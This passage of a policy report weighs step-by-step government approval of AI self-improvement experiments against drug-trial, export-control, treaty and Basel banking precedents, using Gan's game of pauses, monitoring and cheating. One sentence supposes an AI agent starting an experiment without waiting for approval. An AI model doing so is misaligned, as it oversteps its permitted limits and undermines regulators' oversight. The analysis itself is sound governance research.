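Drug trials resemble AI research more closely than satellite sales do, because a drug company needs permission to run an experiment and uses the result to plan its next step.

To start a trial of a new drug in the United States, a company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application, which can run to thousands of pages. The trial may go ahead after 30 days unless the FDA puts it on hold, though an ethics board must also approve it. In Australia, the company notifies the national regulator, which does not evaluate the proposal at that stage. An ethics committee reviews both the science and the ethics. Both countries approve individual trials, so the main difference is who reviews them and how much evidence the reviewers expect.

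The delay in the American system comes before the official review. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US health department (HHS), calls the 30-day review period comparable to China's and Australia's. But companies take an average of 380 days to get from requesting a preliminary meeting with the FDA to submitting the application. *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), from the American law firm Cooley, compares this with 220 days in China. Some of this time is spent on laboratory work that a careful company would do under any rule.

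Much of the rest comes from uncertainty. In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, Mikhail, a senior FDA official, writes that companies submit more data than the FDA needs because they don't know what it wants and fear a hold. The FDA thinks asking only for evidence relevant to a first trial could save 6 to 12 months. If so, the 30-day review accounts for only a thirteenth to a seventh of the two combined.

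The most detailed comparison with Australia comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that campaigns for faster trials. IFP's *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026) estimates that getting from choosing a drug candidate to giving the first dose takes about 26.5 months in the United States and 19 months in Australia. These figures vary by type of drug and are based partly on interviews with executives and investors. By these estimates, a company under the American rules moves at 0.72 of the Australian pace, close to the 0.70 calculated earlier for a three-day wait on a weekly AI experiment. Most of the extra time goes to evidence about how the company makes the drug.

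Changes during a trial are even more like step-by-step approval. An American company that wants to adjust a dose may have to file an amendment with the FDA and get approval from the ethics board at every hospital. According to research cited by IFP, the average time from spotting the need for a change to the last approval is 260 days. Trials often test three patients at each dose before raising it. If the first two show that the dose is too low to work, the company can give it to a third patient anyway or ask for an amendment. The FDA intends to help companies write more flexible trial plans at the start, which is much like letting an AI developer describe in one application what it will do after each possible result.

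Early clinical trials have moved out of the United States. China's share of the world's phase 1 trials overtook America's in 2021, HHS reports, and in 2024 China registered more than 7,100 trials of all kinds, 39% of the world total. Australia ran 18.5 trials per million people in 2022, compared with 8.5 in the United States. North American biotechnology companies sponsor 42% of Australia's phase 1 cancer trials.

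Slow approvals can't explain all of this. Australia gives small biotechnology companies a 43.5% refundable tax rebate on research, and IFP estimates that costs there are about 28% lower even before the rebate. China has invested heavily in biotechnology and lets researchers start some trials more freely, which HHS says involves some sacrifice of oversight and quality control. China's rise also followed 2015 reforms that cut its approval backlog, so faster approvals probably contributed, but its state funding grew as well.

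American officials may overstate the gap. Mikhail contrasts trials that "may take up to two years" in the United States with nine months in China, but the American figure is a maximum, while the Chinese one appears to be typical. The evidence that Australia's speed does not reduce safety is also limited. IFP cites more than 18,000 Australian trials since 2006 with no sign of worse outcomes, but serious harm is rare in early trials, so a real difference could be hard to detect.

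The United States has responded quickly. In December 2025 the FDA proposed reducing the animal studies it expects for some antibody drugs, and in June 2026 HHS published its wider plan. In September the FDA (2026) opened a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare applications and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. Its acting commissioner said such reforms would keep the country "ahead of global competitors". *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026), from the trade publication BioCentury, also attributes the changes, and a parallel effort in Congress, to competition from China and Australia.

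The FDA will still decide whether each trial can start. IFP worries that the research institutions could add a layer of review, and wants Congress to let some trials proceed on the institutions' judgment. China still has an advantage where reviews and trial preparation run at the same time, according to BioCentury's *Where TrialBlazer puts FDA ahead* (2026). Submissions under the pilot are due to begin in 2027, so it is too early to know whether trials will return.

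### Why environmental rules seem to cost less

Economists have studied a similar fear about environmental regulation for decades, that factories might move from countries that make pollution expensive to countries that don't. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews the evidence on trade, jobs, factory location, productivity and innovation. It finds statistically significant harm in the short run, particularly in a well-defined group of polluting and energy-intensive industries, but the effects were small compared with general trends in production.

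Europe's carbon market requires companies to hold permits for their emissions. It cut carbon emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012, and its effect on companies' economic performance was either insignificant or positive, according to the OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*. Companies received most of their permits free in those years, which reduced the burden on them.

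Companies and politicians also predicted serious losses from environmental rules, but the research mostly found modest ones. That is a good reason to distrust the largest claims about satellites and drug trials. The best environmental studies are also more reliable than a survey that asks exporters how many sales they lost, because they compare regulated companies with similar companies the rules didn't cover.

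Unlike a pollution charge, an approval rule makes a company wait for permission. A steel mill that pays for carbon can keep running without an official approving each batch. Moving a steel mill is also expensive, whereas a biotechnology company can run its next trial in Melbourne. AI companies are probably somewhere in between, because data centers are expensive and slow to build, but a company can rent computing power in another country and run its experiments there. Unless a national approval rule covered a company's work abroad, developers could avoid it as biotechnology companies do.

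The average effect can also be much smaller than the effect on some industries. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that the harm was concentrated in the most exposed industries. An approval rule for AI self-improvement would apply to perhaps a handful of companies, all of them highly exposed.

### What carries over to AI

A rule can slow companies down even if officials approve almost everything. The satellite companies lost time waiting for permission that they nearly always received, and drug companies lost more time preparing for the review than waiting for it. The pace formula used earlier counts only the wait, so it may underestimate the burden. Suppose an AI developer with a three-day wait also spends two days gathering evidence that the reviewer might want, and can't do anything else useful in that time. With a weekly research cycle, its pace falls from 0.70 to 0.58. With a daily cycle,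 it falls from 0.25 to 0.17, which in Gan's model would be enough for a developer with a six-month lead to eventually lose first place. Clear instructions about what to submit could therefore help as much as faster reviewers.

Step-by-step approval could take a larger share of a small AI developer's budget than of a leading company's, even if the leading companies filed the most applications. In the Air Force study, complying with export controls cost the largest space contractors about 1% of their foreign sales and the smallest suppliers almost 8%.

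The strongest argument for loosening the satellite rule applies only partly to AI. Export controls are meant to keep technology away from an adversary, and they fail if the adversary can buy it elsewhere. An approval rule for AI could still prevent accidents in a state's own laboratories even when rivals have looser rules.

Satellite and encryption licensing restricted sales more than research. American space companies increased their research spending while they lost customers abroad. An approval rule for AI would slow the research itself, so drug trials are a better guide. But a drug takes about a decade to reach the market, so the 7.5 months that a company saves in Australia is only about 6% of the total. In AI, the same delay would be longer than the six-month lead assumed in Gan's calculation. If the people most worried about the race are right, a state that comes second in AI may also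 face a rival with a decisive military advantage, whereas a drug company that comes second can still sell a useful drug.

A company that tests a drug abroad still needs FDA approval before selling it in the United States, so the FDA gets another chance to examine it. A government would have no such chance with an AI that a foreign rival used only in its own laboratories.

Security rivalry could lead a government either to keep an approval rule strict or to loosen it. The satellite rule stayed strict for 15 years, despite the industry's complaints, because the government feared helping China's military. In an AI race, fear of China would instead be an argument for letting American developers move faster. A government might then loosen an approval rule much sooner than Congress loosened the satellite rule, and under less commercial pressure.

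These cases probably also exaggerate how often strict rules collapse. They attracted official studies because the affected companies complained loudly and the government was considering reform. Strict rules that cost companies little, or that governments kept despite the cost, are less likely to lead to a report on lost competitiveness. Even in these cases, the government kept reviewing the most sensitive exports and every first trial of a new drug.

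For AI, the time it takes to correct a mistake may matter more than the average burden of approval. The United States lost 10 points of its share in geostationary satellites over eight years, which gave it time to measure the loss and argue about the cause. An AI lead could mostly disappear within a year, as in the earlier calculation with daily research cycles. A government that adopted step-by-step approval would need the power to change the approval unit within weeks. Congress took that power from the president when it wrote the satellite rule into law.

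## When does keeping the agreement pay more than breaking it?

In the satellite, encryption and drug cases, a government could loosen a rule it found too burdensome. A state that has promised other states to keep an approval rule can't lawfully loosen it alone. Its leaders can ask for new terms, withdraw or cheat, and cheating would let the state move faster while its rivals keep waiting for approvals. Scholars of international relations disagree about how often governments break agreements for that kind of advantage.

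### Deeper agreements and larger temptations

States seem to keep most of their treaties, usually without much threat of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept this but warn against concluding that punishment is unnecessary. Governments may comply so well because they sign treaties that require little of them. As an analogy, they imagine a school district that cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%. A school board member finds no more mistakes at its concerts than at those of a district that cut nothing, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music.

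Downs and colleagues measure the *depth* of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, many famous treaties were shallow. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. Its successor allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

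A deeper agreement offers larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. If one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a while. Threatening to abandon it for two periods is enough to support a 5% tariff reduction. Larger reductions need longer punishments, and even a threat to abandon the treaty forever can't support a reduction of more than about 37%.

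Trade history fits this pattern fairly well. Members of the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), formally authorized retaliation only once. When they agreed in the 1990s to open their markets further, they also made retaliation nearly automatic under the WTO.

By the same measure, a yearly program review is a shallow rule. In the earlier calculation, a developer under yearly review worked at 0.92 of full pace, and a careful company might carry out a similar review anyway. Step-by-step approval is much deeper when research moves quickly. With daily cycles and three-day waits, a developer that skipped the approvals would work four times as fast as one that waited for them. Good compliance with program-level authorization would therefore be weak evidence of how states would behave under step-by-step approval. Governments that planned to start with program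 licenses and tighten the rule later would need to strengthen the penalties as well.

Downs and colleagues think new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement has. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War don't fit their argument for enforcement well, because START cut strategic warheads by about 40% without any formal provision for punishment. They reply that the Soviet system that would have built those weapons was disappearing, so the cuts may have been shallower than they looked. Formal provisions may also matter less than expectations of punishment. Dai credits their article with showing that the superpowers complied partly because they expected a dramatic violation to be punished in some way, regardless of the treaty's terms.

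### Breaches that nobody planned

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom set out to violate a treaty. Officials follow rules by default, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade colleagues who would rather comply. The paper attributes most breaches to unclear wording, governments' limited ability to carry out their promises, and the time it takes to change an economy.

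One of their examples closely resembles step-by-step approval. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defenses in space, but a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union banned testing components of such a system. The Defense Department set up a legal unit that checked each planned test against its own detailed rules. The unit concluded that the test items couldn't work as real components, often because they weren't powerful enough, and the administration maintained that it had kept the treaty.

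The rules were secret, so no Soviet lawyer had seen them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted similar Soviet tests if it couldn't see the limits. An American reviewer had examined every step, but the Soviet Union had no way to tell whether the reviews had any effect. An AI agreement could easily have the same problem if each state approved its own experiments under unpublished criteria.

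More precise wording doesn't always help. The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests was two or three pages long, while START was the size of a telephone book. Chayes and Chayes warn that detail creates loopholes, because anything the text doesn't mention looks permitted. A long definition of a "step" could have the same effect.

Governments also make promises that private companies have to carry out. Inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons program had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both governments were trying to control such exports. An AI regulator could fail in the same way if a researcher or an AI agent started an experiment without waiting for approval.

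This would happen more often with smaller approval units. Suppose 1% of steps mistakenly go ahead without approval. In the hypothetical program with 203 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰³, or 87%. In a program that needs only one approval, the chance is 1%. If every unapproved step counted as defection, an honest state with step-by-step approval would probably be counted as defecting before it finished its first program.

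Chayes and Chayes would handle such mistakes much as the police handle speeding. Drivers on American highways commonly exceed the limit by about ten miles an hour, and officers let most of them go. Treaty partners can similarly save their pressure for serious violations, and otherwise ask for an explanation or help a government that lacks the means to comply. The United States did roughly this when the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty did not allow one. It complained for years and linked the radar to future arms agreements, but kept the treaty in force. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

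That patience would be risky in AI if a rival could use a secret advance within a year. Chayes and Chayes expect states to demand stricter compliance when their security is at stake, but note that even arms treaties have survived some violations. A sensible agreement would probably tolerate a missed approval for one small experiment, but not a hidden training run.

Both sides of the dispute cite the history of oil tankers. From 1954, a treaty limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but monitoring was difficult and many ships ignored it. A 1978 rule required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance was almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes emphasize that port officials could easily check for the tanks, while Downs and colleagues emphasize that officials could detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost its operator about $20,000 a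 day. Since breaches became both easier to see and more expensive, we can't tell from this case which change mattered more.

### Gan's game of pausing and cheating

Gan's paper on AI agreements also includes a game in which both detection and its consequences matter. Two countries, a leader and a follower, can agree to pause AI development, and either can secretly continue. The game assumes that each country values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at 4, and expects half the control if both pause or both continue. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one continues and 40% if both do. Continuing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

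If both countries pause, each receives 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. A country that cheats successfully takes full control and receives 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2.

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

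Without monitoring, this is a prisoners' dilemma, and both countries end up racing. Gan therefore lets them pay for monitoring, which may reveal a secret advance. Monitoring has to reveal it within the *response window*, the time a compliant country has to discover and answer the advance before it becomes decisive. In the main example, this window starts at 12 months. If the compliant country detects the advance in time, it can restart its own program, and both countries then receive the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because continuing to wait would give it only 0.6.

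Detection must be likely enough to deter cheating. If the chance of detection is q, a cheat's expected payoff is 1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q). This is no better than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement once q reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Monitoring that would find an average of m violations a month has a 1 − e^(−12m) chance of catching a cheat within 12 months, so m must be at least 0.032, or an average of one finding every 31 months.

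The monitoring must also leave both countries better off than racing, or they won't join. Gan assumes that an amount of monitoring m reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Before that reduction, cooperation gives each country 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The agreement can work with any m between 0.032 and 0.056, since that range satisfies both conditions.

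A state could find this kind of deterrence alarming, because at the minimum level of monitoring, a rival that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. The game assumes that the rival won't try, because cheating is on average no better than cooperating. Reducing the rival's chance of success to 50% would require an m of about 0.058, slightly more than either country would pay for. To be confident of catching a cheat, and not just of making cheating unattractive, a government would need cheaper monitoring.

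### Adding an approval burden

Gan's game has no approval rule, but it is easy to add a simple one. The extension here is this report's own calculation. Suppose that keeping the rule costs a country b, in the same units as the other payoffs, and that the country avoids this cost by cheating or racing. Cooperation now pays it 2.5 − b, which is 1.5 − b more than racing. With 12-month response windows and Gan's monitoring cost, m has to satisfy

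ln(2.2 / (1.5 − b)) / 12 ≤ m ≤ (1.5 − b) / 27

where ln is the natural logarithm. The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most that the country will pay for.

| Burden b | Gain over racing | Least monitoring needed | Most monitoring accepted | Can the agreement work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.032 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.038 | 0.052 | Yes |
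| 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.044 | 0.048 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.051 | 0.044 | No |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.058 | 0.041 | No |

The burden can reach about 0.24, or about a sixth of what the country gains from cooperating, before the agreement fails. The prize for successful cheating could rise by 0.72, three times as much, before the same thing happened. The burden has a larger effect because it makes cheating more attractive and also reduces what the country will give up to prevent cheating. On these numbers, negotiators should worry more about the burden on honest states than about the gains from cheating.

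By the same calculation, giving every party the same approval unit could save an agreement if that spread the burden more evenly. Both countries must be willing to pay for the monitoring, and the monitoring must deter both of them, so the agreement survives only if it suits the country with the heavier burden. It can survive a total burden of 0.4 if each country carries 0.2, but it fails if one country carries all of it.

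However, an agreement can fail even if it burdens both countries equally. If each carried a burden of 0.3, neither would have an advantage, but both would exceed the limit and the agreement would fail. If one carried 0.2 and the other nothing, the agreement would survive because neither burden would exceed the limit.

When both countries cooperate, each percentage point of control over the technology is worth 0.9 × 0.04, or 0.036, so a burden at the limit of 0.24 is equivalent to losing about seven percentage points of control. A rival could gain that control if a strict rule applied to only one country, whereas shares would stay the same if the rule slowed both equally. Both countries would still have to pay for reviewers and idle time. Keeping shares unchanged is probably the best argument for a uniform unit, provided that equal units slow both countries equally.

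The limit also depends on how a state cheats. The calculation assumes that a cheating state skips approvals and so avoids the whole burden. But a state with a secret laboratory might keep its public companies filing applications to avoid suspicion. If it still carried the full burden, cheating would be less attractive, and the limit would rise from 0.24 to about 0.39. Halving the cost of monitoring would help more, raising the original limit to about 0.55.

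### Strict approval can pay for itself

So far, we have treated approval only as a burden. If reviewers also prevented accidents, a strict rule could make cooperation more valuable. Suppose approvals cut the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 5%. Surviving with half of the control is worth 3 to each country, so the cut adds 0.05 × 3, or 0.15, to each country's payoff from cooperating.

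A five-percentage-point reduction in risk would be enough to sustain the agreement under the uniform rule. It would lower each country's burden from 0.3 to a net 0.15, well below the limit of 0.24. A reduction of about two points would also be enough. But if one country alone carried a burden of 0.4, a five-point reduction would leave it with a net burden of 0.25, and the agreement would narrowly fail.

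More generally, each extra 0.1 of burden must reduce the risk by at least 3.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. In this example, eliminating the whole 10% risk would add only 0.3, so no reduction in risk could justify a burden above about 0.54 at Gan's monitoring cost.

It is hard to say whether step-by-step approval would reduce the risk by even two points more than a program license would. If reviewers approved nearly everything unchanged, as officials did with satellite exports, the burden would remain but the benefit might be very small.

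States could also disagree about whose developers should bear the burden of reducing risk. Both countries benefit from a lower chance of catastrophe, but each country's developers carry their own approval burden. A government might therefore want its rival's laboratories to need approval for every experiment and its own to need only a single license. Using the same unit of approval for both countries would at least prevent that arrangement.

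Gan considers requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, which adds no approval burden. In his simulations, this requirement reduces the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. If the 10% risk in the game fell by the same proportion, the payoff for cooperation would rise from 2.5 to 2.6. Safety research done while waiting for approval might offer a similar benefit, and developers would lose less by waiting if they could use the time well.

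### The response window gets shorter

Gan's agreement becomes harder to maintain even if both countries obey it, because they stop making their AI more capable but keep acquiring chips. The later a secret program starts, the more computing power it can use and the sooner it can reach the leader's frozen level. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year in, and 5.7 months if it started two years in.

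The shorter the response window, the more monitoring the countries need. Deterrence costs more than they gain from cooperating once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If the leader needed two months to restart its program after discovering a breach, that point would come after 10.9 months. Halving the monitoring cost would keep the agreement workable until month 31.8, when so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the game no longer applies.

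An approval burden shortens the time an agreement works. If we interpolate between Gan's dates, the agreement would work for just under 12 months with a burden of 0.1 on each country, and for less than 4 months with a burden of 0.2. The equal split that was sustainable at the start would therefore soon become unsustainable.

It also matters who carries the burden. If only the leader carried the burden of 0.2, the agreement would last about 14 and a half months, but if only the follower did, it would again last less than 4 months. The results differ because Gan lets the window for catching the follower shrink but keeps the window for catching the leader at 12 months. The difference could disappear if the leader's secret program also benefited from more chips.

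Faster research could raise the burden of a fixed wait while the window shrinks. The burden of an approval rule could therefore rise from below the limit to above it even if the rule stayed the same. The parties could plan for this by requiring faster reviews, or larger approval units for low-risk experiments, once research cycles fell below an agreed length.

Closely matched rivals may have the most to gain from a truce, but they would have less time from the beginning to respond if one of them broke it. An article in Lawfare argues that a close race makes a truce more sensible, because cooperation can preserve the balance of power and let both countries obtain the technology at around the same time. Gan's results suggest that such a truce would also be harder to enforce. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but remained six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months.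 Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the countries would pay for.

### How far does a pause resemble an approval rule?

The largest difference is that work continues under an approval rule. In Gan's game, each country gains 0.9 from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from spending less on development. Developers waiting for approvals would still pay for researchers and data centers, so they might save very little of that 0.6. If they saved none, each country would gain only 0.9 more from cooperating than from racing, even with no approval burden. The agreement would then fail unless monitoring cost less than about 12 per unit, compared with Gan's 27. The limit of 0.24 is therefore too high for an approval rule that reduces risk no more than a pause does, unless monitoring is much cheaper.

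Cheating might also gain less under an approval rule than under a pause, because the rival keeps advancing. In the earlier catch-up calculation, a follower at full speed never overtook a leader moving at 0.70 of its usual pace, but did overtake one moving at 0.15. Breaking a moderate approval rule might therefore leave the follower in second place, while breaking one that slows the leader much more would be more like breaking a pause.

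The payoffs are illustrative, since Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. Different risks can also change the result a great deal. In his separate simulation of AI development, racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The agreement becomes workable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and stops being workable after 10.4 months.

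He also assumes that a leader overtaken during the pause loses its strategic position. But in the same simulation, a leader that waited all 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower's secret advance would not be decisive.

Finally, the monitors in the game never raise a false alarm. This is a serious omission for step-by-step approval, where honest mistakes could be common. If a mistaken accusation started a race, an honest country would lose 1.5. A 16% chance of this would mean an average loss of 0.24, equal to the largest sustainable approval burden. An agreement that treated every missed approval as defection would create a much higher risk, because the hypothetical program has an 87% chance of at least one mistake. The parties would need time to investigate, as Chayes and Chayes recommend, but an investigation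 would use up some of the response window.

### Is restraint rational if the other side might race?

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Gan's payoffs partly support this, since each country receives 2.5 from mutual restraint and 1.0 from a race. But each would receive more by cheating successfully. Restraint is therefore rational for a country acting on its own only if it expects the other to comply and the monitoring is good enough.

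Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in a companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that governments can constrain AI development in ways that independent auditors can check. If they are right, an agreement could satisfy the condition for deterrence. Both countries would still have to find the checks worthwhile, and monitoring alone can't make either country trust the other to comply.

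An essay in Fortune (2026) compares AI competition to a stag hunt, a form of assurance game in which hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Gan's game has the same structure once the countries have paid for enough monitoring. Each country then does best by matching its rival, whether the rival keeps the agreement or races. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium, in which neither country can gain by changing course alone.

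Wagman wants each side to be sufficiently confident that the other is also restraining itself, and the game can be used to calculate how confident each must be. Suppose both countries buy as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for. With no approval burden, a country does better by keeping the agreement if it sees at least a 36% chance that its rival will keep it too. If each country has a burden of 0.2, which an honest country still bears when its rival cheats, the required chance rises to about 84%. A burdensome rule can therefore fail because countries distrust each other, even if they would have reason to keep it if they trusted each other.

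Faster detection would reduce the need for trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that AI chips include a secure processor that could prove to other countries what the chips had done and what they would be able to do. It argues that near-real-time verification would make early defection less useful, since other countries could respond before the cheater had gained much. In Gan's constant-speed formulas, a follower caught after one month would have closed only about one month of a six-month lead.

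At the cost Gan assumes, detecting violations within an average of one month would cost 27, or 18 times the gain from cooperation. Verification this fast would have to be far cheaper to be worthwhile. That may be possible, because much of the cost would come from designing and installing the hardware, after which each additional check could cost little. If monitoring became fast and cheap, a country could bear a much heavier approval burden without being tempted to cheat.

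Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could weaken the system by stockpiling chips without the secure processor, tampering with existing ones or compromising the factory. They suggest thoroughly testing about one in every thousand finished devices. That would give inspectors a 63% chance of examining at least one device from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. If the test reveals the flaw, this is well above the 32% chance of detection that deters cheating in Gan's example. But someone who wanted to steal a powerful model might need to compromise only one device, and the same testing would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of selecting it.

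## Would one rule weigh equally on every party, and could it be checked?

Under Gan's payoffs, a shared approval unit can help an agreement survive if it slows both countries about equally and each can tell whether the other is complying. Using the same wording for both countries doesn't guarantee either condition. Bank regulators found this after 1988, when twelve industrial countries adopted a common standard, partly to make competition between their banks fairer.

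### The Basel accord and Japanese banks

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Its capital, which comes mainly from shareholders, absorbs the losses when borrowers don't repay. The 1988 Basel accord required internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. As Rodríguez (2002) explains in *International Banking Regulation*, a $100 loan to a company counted in full, so it required $8 of capital, while a home mortgage counted at half its value and American government bonds didn't count at all.

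Much of the pressure for a common rule came from American worries about competition. *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* (Oatley 2000) recounts how Congress wanted safer banks after the Latin American debt crisis, because the nine largest American banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. The banks objected that stricter requirements would help their Japanese rivals, so Congress tied the requirements to an international agreement. A government that would accept an approval rule for AI only if its rivals did too would be in much the same position as Congress.

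According to Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, the accord's unstated goal was to remove the cheap funding that had helped Japanese banks capture more than a third of international lending. If investors had expected it to succeed, Japanese bank shares should have fallen as the news came out. Wagster measured how the share prices of 57 banks in seven countries responded to 18 announcements between January 1987 and July 1988, after accounting for general market movements. Shareholders in the Japanese banks gained about 32%, while there was no significant overall effect in the other six countries.

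According to *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review for the Basel Committee, Wagster concluded that investors saw the accord as ratifying the market share Japanese banks had already won and easing political hostility toward them. But an earlier study of 27 banks and 12 announcements, which Wagster co-wrote, had found that American banks lost most and that the effect on Japanese banks was unclear. Share prices also reflect only what investors expected at the time, and those expectations may have been wrong.

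*In Search of a Level Playing Field* (Scott and Iwahara, 1995) examined how Japan and the United States put the accord into practice. It also concluded that the accord had not significantly leveled competition, and attributed this to differences in government safety nets, accounting, taxes and styles of regulation. Safety nets matter because shareholders who expect the government to rescue a bank will accept a lower return, which lets the bank raise capital cheaply.

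Jackson and colleagues cite estimates that shareholders' money cost American banks 12.0% a year in the late 1980s, after inflation, and Japanese banks 3.2%. If a bank met the whole 8% requirement with shareholders' money, the $8 behind a $100 company loan would cost 96 cents a year in the United States and 26 cents in Japan. Banks could use cheaper kinds of capital for up to half of the requirement, so these figures overstate what they paid. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the same requirement was a much heavier burden for American banks than for Japanese ones.

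The burden also shifted over time. The accord let banks count 45% of the unrealized gains on their shares as capital, which favored Japanese banks because they owned so many shares. When Japanese share prices fell, this capital shrank and the clause became a burden. *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior* (Ito and Sasaki, 2002) found evidence that banks with less capital responded by lending less between 1990 and 1993. In 1998 Japan's parliament loosened the common rule for Japanese banks by letting them count 45% of their unrealized gains on land as well. *Revisiting the Level Playing Field* (Chakraborty and Allen, 2007) found that this did not change total lending in Japan, but that stronger banks moved into more profitable business loans and lent less in the United States.

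Countries also resist changing definitions that favor them. Oatley reports that when the Basel Committee tried to update the accord, German authorities delayed the proposals in order to protect advantages that the original gave German banks. The parties to an AI agreement would probably need to revise its definition of a step much more often than bankers revised theirs.

Jackson and colleagues reviewed more than 130 papers and found no persuasive evidence either way on whether the accord had leveled competition. The average capital ratio of major banks rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though pressure from investors may explain part of the increase. A common rule may therefore have made banks safer without making competition fairer. Rodríguez, a critic of the accord at the Cato Institute, thinks competition among national regulators is healthy anyway. That argument is harder to accept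 for AI, where one country's leniency could endanger all the others.

### Why the same approval rule could cost one state more

Qualified reviewers would be scarcer in some countries than in others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number of researchers relevant to the most advanced AI in the thousands or tens of thousands. Anyone able to judge an application for a self-improvement experiment would probably come from this group. A state that needed 100 reviewers would give up 1% of its experts if it had 10,000 and 10% if it had 1,000. It could hire less experienced people, but they would either take longer or miss more.

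Automation would also make the burden unequal. A fixed wait holds up more research when research cycles are short, so the state with the more automated research, presumably the leader, would lose more progress.

Developers also divide their work differently. One might test an idea in 40 small experiments and another in four large ones, so a rule that required approval for each experiment would require ten times as many applications from the first developer. A rule that covered only experiments using more than a certain amount of computing power would favor whoever could learn the most from small ones. That might be a country short of chips, because its researchers have had more practice with small experiments.

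Some regulators would be much closer to developers than others. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the METR employee who argued for open research describes how slowly outsiders learn about a company. METR sent AI companies written questions, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss everything while the companies decided what to redact. A friend of the employee compared the process to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of a door that might be unlocked. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An inspector in the building can ask a question and get an answer the same day, but working beside the developers every day may also lead the inspector to share their priorities.

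Suppose two states require approval for every experiment, and officials answer in a day in one state and in a week in the other. If each experiment takes seven days, research runs at 88% of full pace in the quick state and 50% in the slow one. If each takes one day, those figures fall to 50% and 13%, and fifty experiments that each depend on the one before would take 100 days in the quick state and 400 in the slow one.

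Program-level authorization would make this difference much smaller. If one review a year took a day in one state and a week in the other, both would work at 0.98 of full pace or better. Reviewing a whole program would probably take longer. If it took 30 days in the faster state and 210 in the slower one, they would work at 0.92 and 0.63 of full pace, still a narrower gap than under step-by-step approval.

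The effect on a race depends on which state is slower to approve experiments. The table uses Gan's constant-speed formulas with a six-month lead, one-day research cycles in both states and approval for every experiment. Gan did not model this case, and the waiting times are invented. The effect also depends on whether developers need approval to reproduce a method their rival has already found, so the table shows both possibilities.

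| How quickly officials answer | Lead after a year if copying needs no approval | Lead after a year if copying needs approval too |
|---|---|---|
| In a day in both states | 3.6 months | 6.0 months |
| In a day for the leader, a week for the follower | 4.1 months | 10.1 months |
| In a week for the leader, a day for the follower | 1.4 months | 2.9 months |

If copying is exempt from approval, the lead shrinks from six months to 3.6 months even when both states review equally fast, because the leader slows down while copying, the follower's main source of progress, continues at full speed. The same approval unit therefore preserves the balance only if approvals slow copying as much as they slow original research. A leader would want copying to count as a step that needs approval.

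An agreement could reduce the inequality by stating that no approval takes effect for seven days, however quickly officials decide. A state with faster officials would then gain nothing from their speed. But it would bear a heavier burden for the sake of fairness, and in Gan's game an agreement can fail because the burden on both countries is too heavy. A state might still be tempted to neglect its reviews, since officials who barely read the applications would cost less and refuse fewer of them.

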